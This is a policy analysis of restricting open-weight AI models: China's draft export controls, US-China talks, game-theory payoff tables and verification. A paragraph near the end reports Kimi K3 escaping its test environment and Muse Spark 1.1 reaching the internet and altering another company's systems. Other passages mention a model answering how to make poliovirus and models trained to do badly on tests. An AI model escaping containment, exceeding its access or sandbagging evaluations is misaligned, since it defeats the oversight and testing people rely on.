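People with a strong reason to continue generally managed to, through PGP, a VPN or a blockchain company that still accepted their transactions. None of these studies measured how many determined criminals gave up, so restrictions may still reduce misuse. But the studies show that a large fall in total use is weak evidence that the most dangerous users have stopped.

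How long a restriction lasted depended heavily on what people could get from other sources. American encryption controls held while American companies dominated the market but became untenable as foreign products improved. British courts had to keep adding piracy sites to the list of blocked sites, which had passed 125 by April 2015. India's ban on TikTok, which began in June 2020, lasted for years because the government kept enforcing it and users had Instagram and YouTube instead. India accepted those substitutes, but a government that banned a dangerous AI model would not want users to switch to an equally dangerous foreign one.

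### How weights differ

Leading models are much larger than the files in these earlier cases. PGP fitted on a floppy disk, and a film takes up a few gigabytes. At 100 megabits per second, downloading the compressed 1,400-gigabyte version of Kimi K3 would take about 31 hours. That would deter curious hobbyists and reduce the number of volunteers offering copies through torrents, but it would not stop a criminal group, which could store the file on a single large hard drive. Small models are no harder to share than films, since a 15-gigabyte file takes about 20 minutes to download at the same speed.

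Hardware is a bigger obstacle to using open-weight models than it was to using earlier copyable files. Anyone with an ordinary computer could use PGP or watch a pirated film, but the largest models need a server full of accelerators. Until smaller models catch up, governments can also intervene by controlling hardware, an option they did not have with encryption.

Another difference makes weights harder to restrict than Tornado Cash or TikTok, which both need other users. Tornado Cash hides a deposit among other people's deposits, so it protects its remaining users less well when new deposits stop. TikTok has little to offer without an audience. A model gives the same answers even if only one person is running it. Open models benefit from a community that fixes bugs and writes supporting software, but an attacker with a working copy can manage without one.

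Models also go out of date faster than encryption programs. A company that wants the best available coding assistant will lose interest in a two-year-old model, so stopping new releases gradually reduces the value of old copies. Stopping releases helps less against misuse, because an old model that can break into unpatched hospital computers remains dangerous as long as those computers stay unpatched.

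The most important difference between encryption and leading AI models is the number of possible suppliers. Researchers had published the mathematics of strong encryption, and a few good programmers could turn it into a product, so companies in 35 countries were selling encryption by 1999. Training a leading model takes a large cluster of chips and a specialised team, and only a handful of companies have managed it. Washington would have needed dozens of governments to cooperate to stop the supply of foreign encryption. The strongest open-weight models in late 2026 come mainly from companies in China, so the Chinese government alone could cut off most of the supply.

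## Will China restrict its own open models?

China's government lets its companies publish even their strongest models, but since October 2026 it has required them to register some releases with the Ministry of Commerce first. A draft export rule would replace registration with a licence for the largest and most capable models. Officials promise to issue the licence almost immediately to companies that want to publish weights, so the rule may stop very few releases. But it would give Beijing the legal power to block a release before the weights are first uploaded, which Washington does not have over Chinese models.

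In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. He infers that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

Chinese regulators' decision in 2026 to block Meta's purchase of Manus supports his view. Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and main staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. According to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine 南风窗, Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April. In August Manus announced that the deal was off. If Beijing could undo a sale between a company in Singapore and one in California, it could surely order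 a company in Hangzhou not to release its model weights.

### Why Beijing has allowed open releases

In their August article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, Cheung and Wang put the shortage of computing power first. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which left it two years behind. The best Chinese models trail American ones by months in most tests, so two years overstates the gap between models. But China's big technology companies put less than $40 billion into AI in 2025, compared with $350 billion or more from the four largest American ones.

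Webster points out that Chinese startups struggle to serve their users and train the next model with the few chips they have. Publishing weights partly makes up for this shortage, because foreign hosts run the model on their own chips and developers elsewhere improve it at their own expense.

Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Most AI developers write code for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, so it is hard for them to switch to another brand. A chipmaker with a popular model's weights can adapt its own software to that model. Liang thinks Chinese products are quickly wearing down Nvidia's advantage, though he also said it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) reports that in June the delivery company Meituan released a model with about a trillion parameters that it had trained and run entirely on Chinese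 hardware.

Another motive for keeping models open is influence abroad. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and promises to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to finance development, except that members of the new organization can already download China's models. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too. This has not yet happened on a large scale, and a government that downloads a model under the MIT licence does not have to adopt anything else.

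Beijing also wants to be independent of foreign suppliers. A Chinese bank that uses a foreign closed model sends its data abroad and could lose access overnight. A Chinese closed model would keep the data at home, but its owner could still cut the bank off. Banks, ministries and the armed forces that have a model's weights can run it offline and train it further on secret data. This is a good reason for Chinese institutions to have the weights, but not for releasing them to everyone, since the government could order developers to hand them over privately.

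Chinese companies also have their own commercial reasons to open or close their models. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that the company kept its main model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after the success of DeepSeek's R1. He said Z.ai could not enter the American market with an API alone because customers would not trust a Chinese company. ByteDance, however, keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has sold some of its best Qwen models only through an API. In January 2026, Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted to publish all the weights and managers who cared more about API revenue. China could therefore end up with fewer leading open models even if the government never restricts them.

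### What could change Beijing's mind

President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July that countries should encourage open source. Webster thinks some observers read too much into that line when they took it as a promise to keep releasing models. The phrase Xi used comes from a 2017 government plan, which predates large language models, and he called for security and control in the next part of the speech. In Webster's view, Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

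Webster considers it unlikely that Beijing will close its models once dissidents can use them to organise, though foreign commentators often predict this. Anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts, whether or not an AI model wrote them. Developers also train some political discipline into the weights before release. A dissident could run a model privately, but running the strongest ones at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

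He takes the risk of cyberattacks on China more seriously. When he wrote in mid-August, joint British and American tests had found Chinese models well behind the best American ones at hacking, so officials had some reason to wait. That reason weakened once GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks. Chinese hospitals and factories use much of the same software as foreign ones, so an attacker can use a Chinese model against them just as easily.

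Officials were considering limits before then. According to a Reuters report that Cheung and Wang cite, the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by early July to discuss restrictions on the most advanced models. At those meetings, officials raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. This would matter for enforcement because an employee can defeat a ban on publishing weights by leaking them.

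### Proposals for tiered rules

Chinese legal scholars have mostly argued for sorting models by risk. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

| Tier | What a developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose technology | File with a regulator |
| Strategic and frontier technology | Pass a security assessment and comply with substantive export controls |
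| Core technology for national security | Keep it closed, or open it only within a strictly controlled group |

Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of dangerous capabilities instead. Developers could not publish a model if people could use its weights to work out how to make parts of a chemical or biological weapon, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Such a list would match the danger more closely than a test based on size, but someone would have to evaluate each model before release. Read literally, the part about vulnerabilities would probably cover every leading model already, because finding bugs is part of ordinary programming. In late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the idea of tiers to a general audience, which suggests that the idea had some official support.

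Chinese courts may also influence how companies release models. On September 7 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes. It allows judges to excuse developers from liability for what others do with code modules for AI software that the developers gave away, provided they have publicly explained what the code does and its security risks. In an article on 虎嗅网, the lawyer You Yunting found that the licences for DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 contained only short disclaimers, which he thought might not be enough. A developer might be able to fix this by describing the risks in the documents published with the model. It is also unclear whether judges would treat weights as code modules. The opinion gives companies a reason to warn users but does not stop them from publishing.

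### What Announcement No. 48 would restrict

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biotechnology and solar power. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports that 14 would be prohibited, meaning companies could not export them, and 26 would be restricted, meaning companies would need a licence to export them.

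According to Rong, the draft restricts the core technology of a large model if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first test will probably catch few Chinese models that the other two miss. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Using the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters would reach the threshold only after training on this many tokens:

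10^26 ÷ (6 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 4.5 × 10^14

That is 450 trillion tokens, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek used. The second test counts all of a model's parameters, not just the active ones, so it suits the large but efficient models that Chinese laboratories tend to build. A developer could avoid it by keeping its model to 1.9 trillion parameters.

The top-ten test can catch a model that is below both numerical thresholds, but it is harder to apply than a parameter count, which a developer can check before release. A model's ranking depends on which benchmarks officials choose and what competitors have just published, so a model that ranks ninth when its developer applies for a licence might be twelfth a month later.

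Rong applies the tests to several existing models. The table also includes Kimi K3.1 Pro. People's Daily calls it the largest open model in the world, so it must have at least as many parameters as Kimi K3.

| Model | Test it meets | Weights public before October 16? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Size, with 2.8 trillion parameters | Yes, from July 27 | Exempt |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Top ten, with only 1.6 trillion parameters | Yes | Exempt |
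| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | Size, with more than 2 trillion parameters | No, it is a closed model | Restricted |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Size | No, Moonshot published them on November 4 | Covered by the temporary registration duty |

Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are exempt because the announcement excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. American export rules similarly exclude published information, so both countries' rules apply only to weights that are still private.

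Other entries in the draft could affect open models. Rong reports that the draft would prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for the data most important to national security. It would restrict exports of models trained on "important data", which is less sensitive. It would also restrict some agent technology, such as a system that can coordinate at least 60 agents at once and meets set standards for speed and consistency. A developer might therefore be free to publish a model but need a licence for the software that turns it into a team of agents.

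The cyber entries may be the most important. The draft restricts AI-assisted technology for finding vulnerabilities and prohibits AI-driven technology for generating and altering malicious code. The ministry said that non-state groups could use malicious code technology to attack critical infrastructure, which is also the main worry about GLM-5.3. These entries probably cover specialised tools, because large models have their own entry. But if officials decided that the prohibition covered a general model that can write working attacks, its developer could not get a licence to publish it, and Beijing could block the release without adopting a new law.

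### Does the first upload need a licence?

The exemption covers weights that are already public, but a new model is private until its developer uploads it. The announcement does not make clear whether the upload is an export that needs permission or the step that makes the model exempt.

The ministry mostly settled this question in its answers to journalists, published the same day. Its spokesperson listed open-source release among the kinds of "technology export" that would qualify for automatic licences and other simplified treatment. Officials issue automatic licences without weighing the merits of each export, mainly to keep a record. The spokesperson said companies could basically export as soon as they filed. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also interprets the draft as leaving already open models outside the controls and allowing automatic licences for future open releases.

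If the draft becomes final as written, a developer will apparently need a licence before first uploading a model that meets one of the three tests, and should get it automatically. A smaller and less capable model will not need one unless another entry covers it. Once the weights are public, the exemption applies and others can copy them freely.

It is less clear how automatic the licence would be in a difficult case. The ministry has not said how long officials may take, or whether they could refuse a model that had done alarmingly well in a hacking test. The word "basically" also leaves room for exceptions. In Chen's terms, the draft puts frontier models in the middle tier but treats their open release much more like the bottom one, because it requires a form rather than a security assessment. The government could make the system much stricter by withdrawing the simplified treatment, and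 by then developers would be used to applying before they publish.

### The registration duty already in force

Since October 16, anyone exporting one of the listed technologies has had to register first on a Ministry of Commerce website, and must do so until the revised catalogue takes effect. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics noted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) that this requirement also covers exports already under way, and that an export control is usually not a ban.

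The duty to register applies when technology is sold to a foreign buyer or licensed for use abroad, or when its owner is transferred to foreign control. The ministry can also require registration in other cases by notice, a little like the letters that the US Commerce Department sends to individual companies. The list does not mention publication, but the MIT licence gives everyone in the world permission to use a model, so an open release can count as licensing for use abroad. On that reading, the duty would apply whether the developer uploads the file to Hugging Face or to ModelScope in China.

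The registration form was clearly designed for private contracts. It has fields for the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected price, all of which are hard to provide for a free download. Exporters must also decide for themselves whether their technology is covered.

DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, registered within about a week. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) relays the news from Yuyuan Tantian, a state broadcaster's account, which presented it as proof that the catalogue draws boundaries and does not simply restrict exports. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as saying that AI companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual". The account has an obvious interest in reassuring foreign customers.

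MiniMax's own statement is better evidence because the company made it to the Hong Kong stock exchange, where a false statement could bring penalties. Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026) reports that the company had completed the registration "required" for open-source release and overseas licensing of several models, including some not yet released. MiniMax at least believed it had to register before first uploading a model. Registering several models in advance also let it avoid delaying each release.

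The founder of a startup that sells AI to foreign businesses welcomed the procedure, telling Cailian Press (*DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, 2026) that smaller companies had been cautious abroad because they had to guess what the rules allowed. The founder expected other open-model developers to follow.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world, on November 4, when the registration duty had been in force for 19 days. The model is above the size threshold, so Moonshot was required to register it. On November 21, People's Daily praised the release and celebrated more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, but did not mention registration. Whether or not Moonshot registered the model, the duty did not prevent its release.

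The public comment period on the draft closed on November 15. The announcement gives no date for a final catalogue, and the rules still appeared to be in draft in early December.

### Controlling who holds the weights

The draft mainly controls who has the weights, and it leaves foreigners free to use the models as a service. Under the ministry's test, the controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. If a Brazilian company sends questions to a Chinese developer's API, the model does not move, so the controls do not apply. They also do not apply to apps, websites and online software, or to lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.

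A serving restriction does almost the opposite, because it ends the paid service but leaves the file free to download.

| What happens to a restricted model | China's draft | A ban on commercial serving |
|---|---|---|
| A foreigner uses it through the developer's API or app | Free | Forbidden |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Simplified licence possible | Forbidden |
| The developer installs it on a foreign customer's servers for the customer's own use | Licence | Allowed |
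| The developer publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence | Allowed |
| A foreign host sells access to weights that are already public | Not covered | Forbidden |

In June the US Commerce Department treated foreigners' access to Anthropic's hosted models as an export. Beijing explicitly says such access is not an export, a position that suits a government that wants to sell AI abroad without giving away the technology behind it.

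If Beijing refused licences for open release, foreigners could still use the newest Chinese models, but only through the developer. The effect on misuse would depend on how carefully Chinese companies monitored their foreign customers. Governments that had chosen Chinese models to be independent would lose the most, because they would again be renting a model from a company that another state can give orders to.

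If Chinese developers kept their best models closed, they would gain customers who now pay foreign hosts, but they would need chips to serve them. China has little spare computing capacity, and the American rule of November makes it harder to rent large amounts abroad. Open release avoids this problem by leaving the hosting to others. As long as chips are short, closing the best models would reduce the foreign use that Beijing has worked to encourage.

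The draft may not clearly cover models that Chinese companies train abroad. If a company trains a model in Malaysia and uploads it from there, the finished weights may never have been in China, and the company could argue that it has exported nothing. Officials could answer that its engineers developed the methods and code in China. The Manus case suggests that a foreign address would not be enough to exempt the company. SemiAnalysis expects the American chip rule to push some Chinese laboratories to train at home, where the weights of a new model would clearly be under Beijing's control until the company published them.

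## Could the United States and China agree on what may be released and served?

By early December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but had not agreed to restrict any model. A general agreement to stop publishing the weights of strong models is unlikely, because China gains much more from open release than the United States does. They could more plausibly agree on a narrow ban, for instance on weights that would help someone make a biological weapon, since a pandemic would hurt both countries wherever it began.

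### What the two governments have agreed

The talks began with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the two delegations planned a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said the aim was to halt the "proliferation" of such models to non-state actors. Taken literally, that would include open weights, because publishing a model's weights makes it available to every such group with the hardware to run it. There is no public sign that either government drew that conclusion.

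Beijing's priorities for the talks included Anthropic's Mythos model, how Washington would control future frontier releases, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models, according to analysts cited in AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). Beijing apparently wanted to discuss open weights to head off an American ban rather than to negotiate a joint one.

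In early September, Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported an American idea that laboratories in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. Bessent then met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

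The two presidents approved the idea at their Washington summit later that month. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House's list of results included a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, due to meet again by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz points out that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel but differed on smaller points. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American term.

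The accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, differ more. In China's official account, Xi Jinping said the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named superintelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But the next day he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on joint guardrails, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders did not discuss in detail what superintelligence means.

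Bessent gave the only specific example, saying in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that Trump and Xi agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. President Biden and Xi reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. Both promises were fairly easy to make, because neither country had announced a plan to do the opposite. A promise not to publish a leading model would be harder to make because it would cost somebody money.

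Neither China's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the White House's September results, as Berkowitz reports them, mentions open-weight models, though officials may have discussed them in private. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on November 10, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest thing to a public commitment on releases, but such an exchange would not oblige either government to hold back a model that tests badly.

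### Two payoff tables

Simple game theory helps explain why an agreement is hard to reach. Suppose each government must either let its companies publish the next dangerous model or restrain them. The numbers below are invented and represent only how much each side likes each outcome. Each cell lists the American payoff first, then the Chinese.

| | China restrains | China releases |
|---|---|---|
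| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A country that releases alone gets 4 because it wins users and developers worldwide. The country that held back gets 0 because it loses those users while attackers can still download the other country's model.

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If China releases, the United States gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding back. The United States does better by releasing in either case, and so does China, so both release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because an American president who was certain that China would hold back would still gain by releasing.

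Now suppose that releasing alone pays only 2, perhaps because attackers would use the model against the country that published it.

| | China restrains | China releases |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **United States releases** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country now does best by copying the other. If both restrain, neither gains by breaking the agreement. But if both release, neither gains by stopping alone, so they can still end up with the worse result. Let p be the probability, in Washington's estimate, that China will restrain:

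expected payoff from restraining = 3p

expected payoff from releasing = 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1

In the second case, restraining is better when p is more than one half. With the first table's numbers, releasing gives a payoff of 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1, which is one more than restraining whatever the value of p. Talks, inspections and a record of kept promises can therefore produce an agreement in the second case by raising p, but an agreement in the first case requires somebody to change the payoffs.

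Developers release new models every few months, so the governments face this choice repeatedly, which can also help an agreement hold. Suppose each government would respond to a violation by releasing everything from then on. In the first table, a government that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, then 1 instead of 3 in every later round. It does not gain overall if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But the threat to retaliate does little to protect against a really dangerous model, because retaliation would not recall the weights.

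### Which table fits the real case?

Which table is closer to reality depends on what the model can do. For a model whose main strength is programming, it is the first. Chinese models already dominate open-weight traffic on OpenRouter, and they would gain even more of this market if only the United States imposed restrictions.

Even the first table may overstate the value of joint restraint to China. American companies keep their best models closed and would go on selling access to them if both countries stopped publishing weights. Chinese companies lack the chips to serve the world, so they would lose their main way of reaching foreign users. If China values joint release at 3 and joint restraint at 2, it faces no dilemma because it prefers that both countries publish. Washington would then have to offer it something in return for restraint.

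Attackers can use a model like GLM-5.3 against either country, which makes it less attractive for one to release such models while the other holds back. But each government may think its own networks are better defended than its rival's, and defenders use these models too.

Biological weapons give the two countries a clearer common interest. MacCarthy, the Georgetown lecturer who wants to ban models that fail a safety assessment, describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon asked a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus, and it answered. The answer does not show that the instructions would work, but if a later model gave working instructions, the virus could spread across borders. CEPA's Elly Rostoum argues that Beijing is unlikely to want such a disaster, because it has as much interest as Washington in keeping supply chains working and in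 its own survival.

Models from both countries have also behaved in ways their developers did not intend, so neither government can assume that only the other's models will cause trouble. MacCarthy cites researchers who found that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, although it did not enter anyone else's systems. Because a contractor misconfigured a cybersecurity test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed American model, reached the internet and altered another company's systems.

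A smaller capability gap between open and closed models could make an agreement more or less likely. While open models are well behind, American officials can hope that defenders have already prepared for the next ones, and Chinese officials may see an agreement to hold back models as a way to keep China behind. If the gap is smaller, each country has models that the other fears, which strengthens the case for a deal. But open models are then also better substitutes for expensive closed ones, so a country that releases models while the other holds back wins more customers.

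Joint restraint would also be worth less if developers in other countries caught up.

### What an agreement could cover

Very few people have proposed a bilateral agreement specifically about open weights. Several have proposed parts of one.

| Agreement | What each government would do | Nearest existing proposal | What it could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common test | Test strong models in the same way before release | CEPA's Rostoum and Anthropic want testing standards; Bessent expects to exchange methods | Prevent publication, if a model that fails has to stay private |
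| Matched delays | Hold weights back for the same period | Apparently none | Give defenders more time |
| Joint list | Stop its companies from serving named models | MacCarthy's ban, with Chinese cooperation | End most commercial service |
| Narrow ban | Forbid publication of weights with specified abilities | Red lines from Rostoum, and small first agreements from Anthropic's chief executive | Prevent publication of a few very dangerous models |

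The United States and China would have to agree on the questions in a common test, the passing score and what happens to a model that fails. Testing can be quick, as the joint British and American work on Kimi K3 showed. An agreement could, for example, forbid publishing any model that turned more than a few of the browser vulnerabilities used in that work into complete attacks, a test Kimi K3 would have passed.

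Rival governments would struggle to share a good test. Developers can train their models to do badly on public questions, and even if the questions are secret, each government must show its rival some of the attacks it worries about most. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group had modest expectations for the first meeting, where he thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model.

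Matched delays would avoid some of these problems, because both sides could count the days. Suppose they agreed to keep weights private until nine months after the first closed model with the same cyber ability went on sale. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models now trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, so the rule would add two to five months. It would mostly burden Chinese companies, since the leading American laboratories don't publish their best weights. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council in September that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again, but he spoke only for OpenAI and did not offer to match China.

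A joint list of models that companies may not serve would close a gap in any American ban, because customers could no longer switch to a Chinese host. Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent would all have to refuse to serve a listed model. MacCarthy proposes cooperation with China to deal with companies that American law cannot easily reach, but does not propose a joint list. If either government could add models at will, it would be tempted to list its rival's best products, so the two would need to agree on a test for adding models. The list would also not stop people from running a listed model on their own hardware.

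Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends controlling who may run AI models through the cloud, at what scale and for which queries. But it proposes that the United States and its partners use these controls against adversaries, so China would have little reason to join in.

A narrow ban comes closest to the second payoff table. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the Security Council that countries start with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). He would then add a global alert system and ways for governments to verify each other's commitments.

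His example concerns use, so it would leave every model online. To restrict open weights, the governments would have to list specific kinds of help, such as reliable guidance on making a pathogen spread more easily, and ban publishing any model that gives them. The Chinese scholar Huang Li has proposed a similar list for domestic law. A ban on biological help would affect few ordinary customers, because they don't choose coding assistants for their knowledge of viruses. China would be much less likely to accept a ban on help with finding software vulnerabilities, which would affect nearly every good coding model.

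The incident channel and self-policing by laboratories are weaker than any of these. They could help after an attack, but Z.ai cannot report misuse of a copy that it doesn't run.

### Does the American market give Washington leverage?

MacCarthy thinks the United States is giving away a bargaining advantage. Its voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, so a Chinese developer can reach American users without any test. He would allow a model on the American market only if it complied with American safety rules, whether it was open or closed, foreign or domestic. China would then have a reason to cooperate on tests, because its companies could lose American users if they refused.

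In the first payoff table, this works if losing the American market lowers China's payoff by more than 1. Releasing alone would then be worth less than 3, so China would do better to restrain as long as the United States did too. Beijing seems to care about access to that market, since possible American restrictions on its open models were among its priorities for the talks.

It is hard to estimate how much China would lose under such an agreement. Free downloads earn a developer nothing directly, but open weights let Chinese companies reach the many customers who will not send them data. Losing American developers would also leave fewer people improving the models.

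The threat works only if companies that comply keep their access. In October the US government ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called this discriminatory and asked Washington to use the AI dialogue instead. As the ministry described it, the order targeted companies because they were Chinese, so a developer could not win those customers back by passing a safety test. Each ban of this kind leaves Washington with less market access to offer in return for compliance. A wider ban would also hurt American startups that use Chinese models, and several of the largest US technology companies oppose one.

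MacCarthy adds that the two countries already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scam centres, and can do the same on AI where their common interest is clear, narrow and technical. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting lists similar work on drugs and telecoms fraud. These examples support a ban on biological help better than a broad limit on open models. Neither government wants its companies to profit from child abuse or scams, but Beijing is proud of its open models.

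### Distillation and chips

The distillation dispute makes it harder to separate safety from commerce. American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American systems by training on their answers. In July, Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones and called this unacceptable. By October, the United States had imposed sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry rejected the charge and credited Chinese companies' own research.

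Negotiators would probably do better to leave distillation to the trade talks. Whether a model was distilled from another doesn't determine how dangerous it is, so a safety test would be the same either way. If American negotiators raise distillation in the AI dialogue, their Chinese counterparts may conclude that a safety rule is really meant to protect OpenAI and Anthropic. American industry is also divided. The companies that signed July's open letter called distillation a normal technique and wanted targeted legal remedies for actual misappropriation, while Anthropic wants to stop industrial-scale distillation.

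Beijing wants looser chip controls more than any other concession, and Washington is reluctant to grant them. Roytburg reports that they were one of Xi's main requests in September. Instead, the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect on November 19, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen.

Chatham House doubts that chip controls are useful in bargaining. It argues that smuggling is widespread, that Chinese developers have learned to do more with less hardware, and that American policy keeps changing. The Trump administration scrapped the AI Diffusion rule and let some of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips go to China with a 25% tariff, while Congress tried to tighten the controls. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably wonder how long any concession would last. But the controls still hurt Chinese companies, so easing them would be worth something to Beijing.

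More chips could also weaken China's reasons for open release. If its companies could serve the world from their own data centres, they would have less need to let foreign hosts serve their models, and they would lose less by keeping a dangerous model closed. However, they could use the same chips to train stronger models. Rostoum, who favours common safety rules, also thinks computing power will very likely decide the AI race and wants the United States to press its advantage. An American government that agrees with her will not trade many chips for a promise to restrict the release of weights.

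### Could either side trust the other's promise?

Many Chinese commentators see the talks as a trap. Asia Times (2026) quotes a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times which argued that Washington no longer expects to eliminate China as a competitor and is trying to keep its lead for as long as possible. A reader who believes this would see an agreed delay in publishing weights as a way to do that. The columnist Chen Xia predicted in the same article, mostly correctly so far, that the September talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no easing of chip controls.

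Trump has added to the uncertainty. Two days before he met Xi in Washington, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology where it was and that China agreed. Xi then spoke, however, of a shared responsibility to manage it. In mid-November, the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive circles when asked about the declaration, according to Yicai.

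A broad deal would also hurt China diplomatically. It has presented open models to developing countries as an alternative to dependence on a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". If Beijing agreed with Washington to keep the best models closed, it would be going back on its offer to developing countries. A ban on help with biological weapons would be much easier to explain to them.

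The two governments also differ in their power to carry out an agreement. Beijing can stop a release by its own companies, and its draft export controls would give it a regular procedure for this. The White House would need a new rule or statute to stop an American company from publishing weights, and the company could challenge it under the First Amendment. China might therefore ask why it should restrain Moonshot and Z.ai when an American court could let Amazon or Meta publish the same kind of model. A narrow agreement would reduce this problem, because a licensing rule for models that give serious help with biological weapons would be easier to defend in court than a rule for every strong model.

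## How would an agreement be checked, and what about third countries?

Two governments could fairly easily check each other's promises about publishing and selling open-weight models, because both activities are public, but they could not easily see which models the other ran privately in its own data centres. Even if both sides kept the agreement, it could fail if a company in a country outside the agreement published or served an equivalent model.

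| Promise | How the other government could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Not to publish a model | Look for the weights online | Who uploaded them |
| To test a model before publishing it | Compare the published file with the tested one | Whether the developer trained the model to do badly on the test |
| Not to sell access to a model | Buy access and test the answers | Sales to a few trusted customers |
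| Not to use a model privately | Inspect data centres and measure what the chips do | Small or hidden sites |

### Published weights

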